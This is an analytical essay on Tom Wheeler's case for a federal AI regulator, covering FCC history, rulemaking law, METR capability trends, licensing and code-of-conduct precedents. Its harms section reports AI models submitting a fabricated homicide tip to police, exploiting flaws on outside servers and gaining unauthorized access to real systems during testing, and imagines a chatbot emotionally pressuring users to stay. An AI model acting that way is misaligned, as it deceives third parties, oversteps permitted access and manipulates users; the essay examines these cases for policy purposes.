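# Tom Wheeler's three challenges of AI regulation

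## Who Tom Wheeler is and what his 2023 essay argues

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman, author and former regulator. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that oversees radio, television, telephone, satellite and cable networks. On June 15, 2023, the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published his essay *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Wheeler argues that any government that wants to regulate artificial intelligence has three problems to solve: AI changes faster than laws do, its uses differ too much for a single set of rules, and nobody has settled who should write the rules or how. He wants Congress to create a specialized federal agency for the job.

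Most of that answer predates ChatGPT. Wheeler and two colleagues designed the agency in 2020 with companies like Google and Facebook in mind, and the design draws a good deal on his years as a regulator and in regulated industries.

### From trade associations to the FCC

Wheeler spent much of his career representing industries he later regulated. He ran the National Cable Television Association (NCTA) from 1979 to 1984 and the wireless industry's association, CTIA, from 1992 to 2004, according to Strand Consult's *The Digital Future Requires Making 5G Secure*. At CTIA he united the industry behind the Telecommunications Act of 1996, as the Wireless History Foundation's *Tom Wheeler* recounts, though he later complained about the law's age.

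When President Obama nominated Wheeler to the FCC, the companies he would oversee applauded, and AT&T called him an "inspired pick." The *Los Angeles Times*' *FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler pushing a packed agenda* reported that broadcasters complained he favored his former employers, and that the chairman of Univision joked that FCC stood for "Friendly Cable Commission." But as chairman, he stopped Comcast from buying Time Warner Cable, sought a $100 million penalty against AT&T for slowing down customers on unlimited data plans, and put broadband providers under stricter rules. The Benton Institute's *How a former lobbyist became the broadband industry's worst nightmare* describes how both associations he had worked for sued the FCC over those rules.

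After leaving the FCC, Wheeler became a fellow at Brookings and at the Harvard Kennedy School. His Brookings profile page, *Tom Wheeler*, lists his book *Techlash: Who Makes the Rules in the Digital Gilded Age?* (2023). In the essay, he asks the same question about AI and gives the same answer, that innovators have made the rules so far because the government has not.

### How a US agency gets and uses its powers

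An American agency can do only what Congress authorizes by statute. The FCC's authority comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which requires it to act in the public interest. Congress left that phrase broad, so its meaning in practice depends on who the commissioners are, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Communications Commission* (2024) explains. The president appoints the five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

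To make a rule, an agency normally follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily legal gazette, and invites public comments. It must consider the comments, respond to them in the final rule, and state the rule's legal basis and purpose. Drafting, comment and revision all happen before the final rule is published. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *Federal Register Tutorial*, the rule then usually takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule. In an emergency, an agency can issue an interim rule first and take comments afterwards.

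Courts then check whether a rule is constitutional and whether the agency stayed within what Congress delegated. For decades, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, a year after Wheeler's essay, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the separate major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before acting on a matter of vast economic and political significance.

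Wheeler's best-known rule protected net neutrality, the principle that the owners of internet networks should not control how customers lawfully use them or discriminate among the sites customers visit. In February 2015, the FCC under Wheeler voted along party lines to classify broadband as a "telecommunications service," a category that carries stricter duties under the Communications Act of 1934. A new majority largely reversed the decision in December 2017, and another largely restored it in April 2024. A federal appeals court suspended the restored order that August, reasoning that Congress had probably never clearly authorized it, and struck it down in January 2025. Congress did not rewrite the categories during those ten years.

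A new AI agency would at least start with a new statute, so regulators wouldn't have to apply language from 1934 to chatbots. But Wheeler also wants the agency to be free to adapt as the technology changes. A broad, flexible mandate is harder to defend in court now than when he wrote, so Congress would have to spell out that flexibility in the statute.

The United States divides regulation among many agencies, most of which cover one sector or one kind of misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) handles financial markets, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles lending and similar services, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination at work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers most industries, but mainly to stop deceptive practices and protect competition. If a company sells the same language model to a bank and an employer, one agency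 can examine the bank's loans and another the employer's hiring, but neither oversees the model itself.

### The agency idea before the essay

In *Placing a visible hand on the digital revolution*, Wheeler (2020) argued for new regulation but did not yet call for a new agency. He argued that the older agencies developed around markets in resources such as coal, oil and ore, which are used up, whereas data can be reused and generates more data. The agencies' statutes, court precedents and staff working habits were all shaped by the earlier kind of economy.

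Wheeler also agreed with the technology companies that current regulation was "too rigid and too slow." He proposed that regulators work the way software developers do now. When he ran a software company in the 1980s, a program moved through fixed steps until it was finished, much like a car. Developers now release a product and keep revising it. Under his approach, which he called agile regulation, regulators would set expected outcomes and revise them often instead of prescribing in detail how a company must operate.

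Wheeler turned to AI near the end of the paper, describing it as algorithms that analyze databases to make a good prediction. His main worry was that the companies with the most personal data would dominate it. This view of AI fits targeted advertising better than a general-purpose chatbot, and it probably explains why privacy and market power take up so much of his later writing on AI.

Other people were working on the agency itself. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge wrote an e-book, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, with a foreword by Wheeler. In February 2020 Gene Kimmelman published a paper at Harvard's Shorenstein Center on the functions of a new digital regulator, according to the publication list in the center's *Digital Platforms & Democracy*. That August, *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020) proposed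 a full design for a Digital Platform Agency.

Their starting point was that antitrust law could not do the work alone, because it acts after the harm and takes too long. They pointed to the government's case against American Express, which began in October 2010 and ended in June 2018. In its place, or rather beside it, they wanted Congress to write two old common-law duties into a statute:

- The duty of care obliges a provider to identify and reduce foreseeable harm from its product or service. Their example was a 1916 case in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick responsible for a defective wooden wheel, even though another firm had made the wheel.
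- The duty to deal obliges the provider of an essential service to serve everyone impartially, as the operator of the only ferry across a river once had to.

The agency would have covered the consumer-facing business of companies with great market power, while existing agencies would have kept their own work. It would have preferred to develop codes of conduct with the industry. If that failed to produce an acceptable result, the agency would have acted on its own, according to *Appendix 3* (2020) to the proposal.

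They did not want to require advance approval, because they thought it unsuited to fast-moving technology. They dismissed the companies' warnings about it by noting that no one had proposed making firms ask permission to innovate. Three years later, the head of OpenAI proposed something close to such a requirement.

*The Need for Regulation of Big Tech Beyond Antitrust* (Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, 2020), a shorter post published that September, added that Congress should create a new expert agency for digital platforms, as it had for railroads, broadcasting and air transport. The precedent fits AI less well, because AI is used within banks, hospitals and employers that already have regulators, whereas a railroad is a business with clear boundaries.

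Wheeler extended his case for a new regulator to AI in *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, published in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. He thought trying to stop or slow AI was futile. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, had said that existing law made no exception for AI. Wheeler agreed, but pointed out that the FTC's main statute dated from 1914. He added that regulators acting separately in their own sectors do not add up to a national policy.

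The April article and the June essay both leave out two parts of the 2020 design, the duty to deal and the limit to companies with great market power. Wheeler does not say what replaces the market-power limit. That limit made sense for a platform regulator because the complaint was dominance. But a small developer can also release a harmful model, so an AI regulator needs another way to decide whom it covers.

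### May 2023 and the essay

On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on AI, and Senator John Kennedy asked each for two or three concrete reforms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first proposed an agency that would license the development of AI beyond a set level of capability and could revoke the license. Senator Richard Durbin called the hearing historic, saying he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them," according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

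Wheeler opens his essay with this scene but leaves out that the witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a Cabinet-level organization. When asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, Christina Montgomery of IBM answered, "I don't think so." She wanted rules for particular uses of AI and feared that waiting for a new body would delay action on present risks when existing regulators could already act. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lack money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

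By Wheeler's account, the harmony ended nine days later. Altman was touring Europe, where the European Union was preparing its AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk. In London he said that OpenAI would try to comply and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. (*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported the remark on May 24, which makes the gap eight days.) Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Altman had also said that "the details really matter," and Wheeler builds the essay on that phrase. He infers that everyone can agree AI needs regulation until someone writes the specific rules.

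Wheeler omits the end of the episode, though his essay came out almost three weeks after it. On May 26 Altman announced that OpenAI had "no plans to leave," according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

Altman's two positions were also more consistent than they look in the essay. At the hearing he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for what models could do at the time, but for later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. His complaint about the European draft was that it might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4, products already on sale, as "high risk." He was asking for strict rules on future models and lighter ones on his current models. This makes Wheeler's story less dramatic but a better example, because Altman and the Europeans both said "regulate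 AI" but meant different systems.

Wheeler sorts the "details" into three challenges. The first is velocity. Companies release new AI faster than Congress and the existing agencies can respond, so a regulator must be able to revise its expectations quickly. The second is what to regulate. AI in a video game and AI that could threaten a power grid need different treatment, so rules should be stricter where the risk is greater and should target the technology's effects more than its construction. The third is who regulates and how. If Washington does nothing, the companies or the European Union will set the rules by default. His answer to all three is a digital agency that identifies a harmful practice and sets a deadline for experts from industry, civil society and government to draft a code of conduct. The code becomes enforceable once the agency approves it, and the cycle starts again as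 new problems appear. He sees only a limited role for the licenses Altman asked for, because they tend to protect the companies that already hold them.

Brookings discloses at the foot of the essay that Google, Microsoft and Meta are among its general, unrestricted donors, and states that no donation influenced the findings. Readers can partly check this against the text. Wheeler agrees with two of the donors on the need for a federal digital regulator, noting that Brad Smith of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had both endorsed one. But he disagrees with Microsoft on licensing, which Smith also supported, and he blames all three companies by name for the privacy practices he wants the agency to confront.

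## The first two challenges: the speed of AI and what to regulate

Wheeler also calls the velocity challenge the Red Queen problem, after the character in *Through the Looking Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. His argument in the Brookings essay mixes history with examples, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes faster than statutes written for the industrial economy can follow.
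2. The agencies that apply those statutes copied the rigid management methods of industrial companies, so they dictate procedures in detail and adjust slowly.
3. Letting companies write their own rules failed with online platforms and would fail again with AI.
4. So the government needs a regulator that concentrates on AI and can revise its expectations often.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If the old agencies could adapt, Congress could give them the job, and if companies regulated themselves well, nobody would need a regulator.

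### Testing the premises

In the podcast interview *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, questioned whether technology is changing unusually fast today. He said it also changed enormously between the late 19th century and 1960, perhaps more than it is changing now. Wheeler agreed that a lot had changed then, but said the pace was slower than today's. He said it took 125 years from the invention of the telephone for a billion people to have one, and under six years for a billion people to use Android.

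The comparison makes Wheeler's case look stronger than it is. The world had fewer than one and a half billion people when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, and each customer needed a wire. Android spread over mobile networks that already existed. Both figures also measure adoption, whereas Rozenshtein had asked about technological change in general. Still, regulators have reason to worry about the speed of adoption, because a harmful feature reaches people as fast as they take up the product. ChatGPT passed 100 million users in two months. Regulators do have less time than they used to between a product's release and its mass use, which is nearly all Wheeler has to show.

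The premise about management is weaker. Frederick W. Taylor taught early 20th-century factories to fix one method for each job and enforce it, and Wheeler thinks Congress built its agencies on the same model. But Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, in 1887, and Taylor didn't publish *The Principles of Scientific Management* until 1911. The FCC's instruction to serve the "public interest" is also a broad standard, not a fixed method.

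Wheeler is right that agencies micromanage. In the 1950s the FCC sided with AT&T against the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy, and the dispute took nearly eight years to reach a court ruling in its maker's favor. More recently, Jamison, Hundt and colleagues' *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), a collection from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports that three of the FCC's main orders under the 1996 Act ran to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes. But if the cause is broad powers and constant lawsuits, a new agency with a broad mandate could easily end up micromanaging too.

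Some of the slowness may also be useful. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the 1996 Act passed, writes in the AEI collection that the required rulemaking steps took a lot of time but reduced the number and size of the agency's mistakes. Hundt wants a new AI commission too, but his account suggests that faster rulemaking could lead to more and larger mistakes, a risk Wheeler doesn't discuss.

Wheeler's premise about self-regulation is a reply to Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, who said that no one in government could get AI oversight right and that he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries." Wheeler replies that platform companies have asked for the same thing for 20 years, and that the results include lost privacy, concentrated markets, manipulation and misinformation. This premise is the best supported, but Congress contributed to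 the failure. Section 230, a provision passed with the 1996 Act, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and Hundt believes policymakers underestimated its long-term consequences. Because platforms were protected from most lawsuits over that content as well as free of most regulation, their record is weaker evidence of how companies that can be sued would behave.

### If Congress is the slow part

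Adam Thierer, an analyst who favors light regulation, starts from nearly the same diagnosis as Wheeler but reaches a different conclusion. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) describes a "pacing problem," the growing gap between what technology makes possible and governments' ability to keep up. Thierer cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once.

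Thierer does not expect a new agency to fix this, because Congress would have to create it and rarely finishes technology bills. He expects "soft law" to fill the gap. This includes industry codes, best practices, supervised trials and other arrangements without direct legal force. His main example is the driverless car. In 2016 the Department of Transportation considered certifying the cars before sale. Congress kept failing to pass a law, and by 2018 the department was publishing voluntary guidance on what manufacturers "should consider," in versions numbered like software releases.

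Wheeler would recognize most of these tools, since he also wants industry and civil society to draft codes together. The two men disagree about enforcement. Wheeler wants a regulator to enforce every code. Thierer concedes that soft law cannot compel anyone, and he accepts binding rules for harms that are immediate, irreversible or catastrophic.

Congress would need to act quickly only once, to create the agency Wheeler proposes. The agency could then revise its own codes, which would be better than relying on a slow legislature alone. But Congress hasn't created it. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission in May 2023, two days after the Senate hearing on AI, and in March 2026 Wheeler was still asking for an agency. When Rozenshtein suggested that gridlock might make it easier to strengthen existing agencies, Wheeler talked about the need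 for digital expertise and did not address the gridlock. The velocity argument shows that an agile regulator would be useful, but not that waiting for one is the fastest way to get AI regulated.

### How big is the gap?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

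At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a rulemaking that lasts t months. If the rulemaking takes twelve months, the newest models at the end can complete tasks about ten times as long as the models the agency studied at the start could. If it takes eighteen months, the increase is 32-fold. Even a code of conduct finished in six months would apply to models with about three times the horizon.

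The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which puts growth in the time horizon over a 12-month rulemaking at between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

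It is less clear how much of this progress carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models also do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

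A time horizon also doesn't measure harm. A scammer needs a few seconds of audio to imitate someone's voice, and a model that can program for 27 hours helps them little. A tenfold longer horizon could leave harm unchanged, or raise it by much more than tenfold if models became able to break into computer systems unaided.

The calculation is more useful for predicting which rules will become outdated. If a rule lists the capabilities that make a model dangerous, the list describes old models by the time the rule takes effect. A ban on fraud doesn't have this problem. So METR's numbers support Wheeler's case for regulating effects more than his case for a new agency.

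### Three classes of harm and four principles

For the question of what to regulate, Wheeler sorts AI's harms into three classes:

- **Old abuses that AI makes easier**, such as fraud and discrimination. Existing statutes already cover them, and he thinks the agencies only need to enforce those statutes.
- **Platform abuses that government never dealt with**, including privacy violations, manipulation, concentrated markets and misinformation. AI makes them worse, but he wants policymakers to start with what the platforms already do.
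- **Harms new to AI**, which nobody can list in advance.

He then names four principles for regulators to apply. The first, a duty of care to look for foreseeable harm and reduce it, carries over from his 2020 design. Transparency means giving outside researchers access to models, telling people when they are dealing with AI, and labeling synthetic audio and video. Safety means keeping AI under human control, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework as a minimum. Wheeler barely defines the fourth principle, responsibility, but points to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document that advises companies. He considers only the duty of care enforceable as it stands and calls the others "only ideals" until a regulator adopts them.

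Cloned-voice scams suggest that even an old abuse may need a new rule. A scammer can take as little as three seconds of audio from an online post and use a model to fake a relative's plea for money. Fraud is already illegal, so Wheeler would class this as an old abuse and say that regulators need only the will to act. But they first have to find the scammer, who may be abroad. The company that supplied the voice model is easier to find, though what it owes the victim under existing law is much less clear. The duty of care would help, since the misuse is foreseeable.

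A company might sell a companion chatbot that keeps lonely users talking by sounding hurt whenever they try to leave. Wheeler lists manipulation among the unsolved platform abuses. Like social media companies, the chatbot's seller wants to hold people's attention, but its method is newer because the chatbot adapts to one person in a private conversation. Transparency offers little protection, since the user already knows the chatbot is a machine. The duty of care offers more, provided that somebody decides how much emotional pressure counts as harm, which Wheeler leaves to the code-writing process.

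The hardest case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On July 18, 2026, it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out small tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page gave no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company disclosed the incident in October, along with cases in which its models had exploited software flaws on outside servers, and said it had turned off live internet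 access for internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

This case belongs with the harms new to AI, because no person set out to deceive the police. The safety principle clearly applies. But Wheeler describes the duty of care as an obligation of anyone who provides a good or service, and Anthropic was not providing anything to the Philadelphia police. A deadline for reporting incidents would probably have helped most, but none of the four principles includes one.

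### Regulating effects or regulating models

Wheeler's preference for effects comes partly from his time at the FCC. Companies complained that tight rules stifled innovation, so he tried three times to write rules about effects instead. He told Frazier and colleagues that the same companies then complained of uncertainty, and he concluded that they wanted no regulation at all. He may be right about the companies he dealt with, but uncertainty is also a real problem, especially for a small firm that has to guess what a regulator will count as harm.

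The opposing view is that some effects are too severe for regulators to wait until they happen. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued this in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, a few weeks after Wheeler's essay. Developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities a new model will have, and they struggle to prevent misuse once it is available. Its abilities can also spread quickly as others copy or steal it. The paper therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, and possibly licenses. A regulator would want to know before release if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

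California put a lighter version of this into law in September 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models inside the company, but does not require them to get state approval before releasing a model.

The two approaches overlap. A duty to look for foreseeable harm already applies before release, and Wheeler agreed in the 2024 interview that policymakers must deal with both the technology and its effects. But he doesn't provide for anyone outside the company to check its work before release. Adding that check would require a definition of which models the rule covers, and at the pace METR measured, that definition would need frequent revision.

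Neither approach fits what happened to Anthropic in an earlier set of tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of the company's models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity testing before deployment. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Approval at release would have come too late, and the incident happened during safety testing, which advocates of pre-release regulation want more of. To cover this case, a regulator would need rules for how companies run their tests.

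### From effects to market power

By February 2026, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 bills about AI. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler warned that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. He was repeating his velocity argument, but now drew a different lesson from it. He wrote that regulating what models do still mattered, but that "the essential governance problem" was how to spread innovative AI applications. He thought solving it meant confronting the power of the companies that control AI.

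He describes AI as a stack of four layers: chips, the cloud computing built on them, the models that run in the cloud, and the applications people use. A company that controls one layer can shut out competitors in the layers above. Wheeler expects this to get worse as competition pushes down the price of models, because the owners will look for profit in applications, where they compete with their own customers. He proposes two steps:

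1. Before any harm occurs, require fair and non-discriminatory access to computing power, models and distribution, subject to security and safety limits.
2. Then oversee the results through safety evaluations, audits, consumer protection, civil rights law and antitrust.

The first step brings back the duty to deal from Wheeler's 2020 design. He insists that it come first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot "see, test, or access." But he conflates an inspector's need to examine a model with a competitor's wish to buy use of it on fair terms. Bank examiners read confidential records that rival banks have no right to see, and an AI regulator could have the same power from its first day.

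In March, Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, applied the new view to the Trump administration's AI plan in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They wrote that the plan listed AI's effects but ignored their causes, "power and competition." They offered four new principles: accountability for those who control AI, access for those who want to build with it, agency (who gets to decide), and action through enforceable rules and an expert federal agency.

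Market power explains some of Wheeler's concerns well, especially privacy and the treatment of smaller developers, but it doesn't explain the hard cases well. A scammer can use a small company's voice model. Competition might make companion chatbots more manipulative, since companies would be competing for the same users' attention. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's test went wrong because the company was dominant, and more competitors would mean more companies running such tests.

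### What the 1996 Telecommunications Act showed

Wheeler bases the February article on the 1996 Act, which he had backed while at CTIA. In his reading, Congress wisely avoided predicting the technology and told the FCC to open the chokepoints that blocked competition. He admits that "scale won" anyway. Much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust case had broken up, merged back together, and a few companies came to dominate cable. He concludes that competition needs constant protection.

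AEI's July 2026 collection agrees that technology quickly outran the act's categories, such as local and long-distance calls, but disagrees with almost everything Wheeler concludes from that. Mark Jamison, the editor, argues that the act succeeded where it removed barriers and failed where it tried to manage competition. His main example is unbundling, which forced local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices. It led to years of lawsuits, and many of the firms that relied on it grew quickly and then disappeared. Mobile service, which the act left largely alone, flourished. Jamison also warns against regulating AI by model type, industry or use case, an objection that applies to Wheeler's risk-based rules as much as to licenses for models.

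Former regulators who defended the act put more of the blame on the lawsuits. "Litigation shaped so much of what the Act eventually became," former FCC commissioner Mignon Clyburn said in Community Networks' *Thirty Years Later, the Telecom Act's Legacy Remains Unfinished*. That makes unbundling a less clear-cut failure, but it doesn't help Wheeler's argument much, because the largest AI companies can also afford to sue.

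Hundt is closer to Wheeler. He defends the FCC's efforts to open the telephone networks and gives nine reasons for an AI commission. But he also concludes from the 1990s that government should not intervene too early against what merely "may appear to be bottlenecks." Wheeler's first step, by contrast, is to open AI's bottlenecks before anyone has abused them.

Jamison and colleagues also supply some of the best evidence for Wheeler. Jamison recounts that before 1996 the FCC required telephone companies to offer data services over open transmission facilities, which unintentionally helped the World Wide Web to grow. Since 1968 customers had also been able to connect their own equipment to the network. These access rules were simple and, unlike the later unbundling rules, didn't require anyone to calculate a fair price for each part of the network. Some of Wheeler's proposals for AI resemble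 the simple rules, such as letting customers move their data or preventing a company from making its own chatbot the default. But fair access to computing power and models requires somebody to decide on a fair price, so unbundling is the closer precedent for it.

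## How Wheeler's agency would write and enforce rules

Wheeler gave licensing only a few paragraphs in 2023 and returned to it in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He argues against it mostly from his experience at the FCC, which administers more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters received theirs partly in return for promoting competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. They later persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those expectations, but kept their exclusive rights. Wheeler expects something similar with AI licenses, which would give the leading developers a barrier against newcomers that they would defend in Washington, where their political influence matters most.

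The comparison is imperfect because broadcast licenses are necessarily scarce. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same town, so the FCC has to limit the number of licenses, which makes each one valuable. An AI agency could license every developer that passes its tests, much as states license drivers. Large companies would still have an advantage because they can spread the cost of compliance over more customers, though codes of conduct also cost money to follow. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some AI proposals could favor powerful incumbents even if they serve a legitimate purpose.

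Wheeler also argues that licenses would cover too little. Altman's licenses would apply only to the most capable models, while anyone can download an open model and modify it. Wheeler compares this to pirate radio. One station the FCC shut down during his tenure consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. This argument conflicts somewhat with his argument about incumbents, because a license that anyone can get around would do little to keep competitors out. Both could be partly true if banks and hospitals bought only from licensed companies while scammers used unlicensed models.

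The best open models now come from China and trail the frontier by some months. A fixed capability threshold would therefore soon cover models that people everywhere have already downloaded, and an American agency could do little about the copies. This strengthens Wheeler's objection. But a license could still keep a dangerous new ability out of general circulation for those months, which would help if, for example, software companies needed time to fix flaws the model can find. Open models are also a problem for Wheeler's own plan, because someone who runs a modified model at home can ignore a code of conduct as easily as a license.

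Wheeler calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea." He would keep the standards and the agency that enforces them, drop the license requirement, and apply the standards to everyone who offers AI. His favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that emitted a weak radio signal and so had to meet FCC limits on interference. The FCC regulated the signal and left the design to the manufacturer. But manufacturers generally have to confirm that a device meets those limits before they sell it. Wheeler doesn't explain why it would be wrong to require a similar safety test, open to any company, before a powerful AI model is released.

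### The six steps

Instead of licenses, Wheeler proposes a six-step procedure for writing codes of conduct. The companion chatbot example under each step is invented.

1. **The agency names an issue and sets a deadline.** It picks chatbots that pressure lonely users to keep talking, and allows six months for a code.
2. **The agency publishes its own analysis.** Wheeler likens this to a prosecutor's brief, which measures the harm and suggests remedies. Agency staff test 20 apps and find that 12 respond to a goodbye by sounding hurt. Their report suggests banning such replies or limiting the length of conversations.
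3. **A mixed group drafts the code.** Its members are experts from industry, civil society and government, including the agency. The companies say that customers want an emotional chatbot, while the psychologists want it to stop at the first goodbye. They agree to ban expressions of guilt or distress when a user leaves. If the user mentions suicide, however, the chatbot must keep responding and offer a crisis line.
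4. **The agency approves or edits the code line by line.** The group gave companies two years to comply. The agency cuts this to six months and extends the ban to messages that apps send later to lure users back.
5. **The code becomes enforceable.** The agency finds an app that still pleads with users to stay, and fines the company.
6. **An advisory group tracks the results and looks for new problems.** Its members come from industry, universities and civil society. After a year they report that conversations are as long as before, because companies now have their chatbots start a suspenseful story just before the user usually leaves. The agency opens a new code.

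The last step is the best part of the design, since companies will look for ways around any code. But the advisory group can't compare the length of conversations unless companies hand over their data, and Wheeler doesn't give the group the power to demand that data.

The example also makes the drafting look easy. Wheeler doesn't say who chooses the members, whether they vote, or what happens if they miss the deadline. (In his 2020 design, the agency would have acted on its own if a code failed.) Even this small code puts safety in conflict with privacy, because a company can't respond to signs of suicide without scanning private conversations for them. Guha and colleagues expect more such conflicts as AI rules become more concrete.

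Wheeler doesn't mention public comment in his steps either. A code that binds companies would normally count as a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the agency would have to publish the draft and respond to comments. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 provides for a similar process, in which a committee of affected interests agrees on a proposed rule and the agency then publishes it for comment as usual. Unless Congress exempted Wheeler's codes, the agency would need time for an ordinary rulemaking in addition to the group's six months.

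### Phones, brokers and the power grid

Wheeler models the procedure on the mobile phone standard, which companies have rewritten from 1G to 5G as the technology changed. Each generation took about a decade, with smaller updates in between. The companies had a strong reason to agree, because a phone that can't connect to the network is worthless. But a company that makes companion chatbots loses money if it lets users leave, so the phone standard is little evidence that companies would write rules that cut their own revenue.

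The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a closer precedent. It is a private, nonprofit organization that most US brokerage firms must join and pay for. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. FINRA submits its rule changes to the SEC, which can reject them. The Securities Exchange Act also lets the SEC add to or delete from FINRA's rules on its own initiative, so the SEC has about as much control as Wheeler wants his agency to have.

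His other precedent is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid. NERC is older than the law that gave it authority, though Wheeler, who misnames it the North American Energy Reliability Corporation, writes that Congress created it after blackouts. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces it to a council formed in 1968, which relied on peer pressure to get utilities to follow its voluntary criteria. In 1997 an expert panel recommended mandatory standards, and NERC and the industry drafted a bill, but Congress didn't pass it. In August 2003 a blackout cut off more than 50 million people, and investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly. Congress passed the law in 2005, using the NERC draft almost word for word.

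This history supports Wheeler's view that somebody has to enforce a code. It also shows how much an industry can shape its own supervision, and that Congress may not act until a disaster happens.

The 2005 law gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) less control over NERC than the SEC has over FINRA. Under the U.S. Code, FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't rewrite the text. It must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on questions of competition. FERC can punish violations itself, but it depends on NERC for the standards. By 2010 this dependence had caused a dispute. A former FERC general counsel recounts in *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* that the commission found NERC was ignoring its directives or carrying them out too slowly.

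NERC is still slow. In 2023 it shortened some comment periods and let drafters skip the final vote on popular standards. About 18 months later, NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) reported only modest gains. The shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all projects combined, and projects were taking longer than the whole period under review. The committee in charge had also become more cautious. When advised to use a quick, informal comment period for a proposal, it chose the slower formal one 83 percent of the time, up from 19 percent before the reform.

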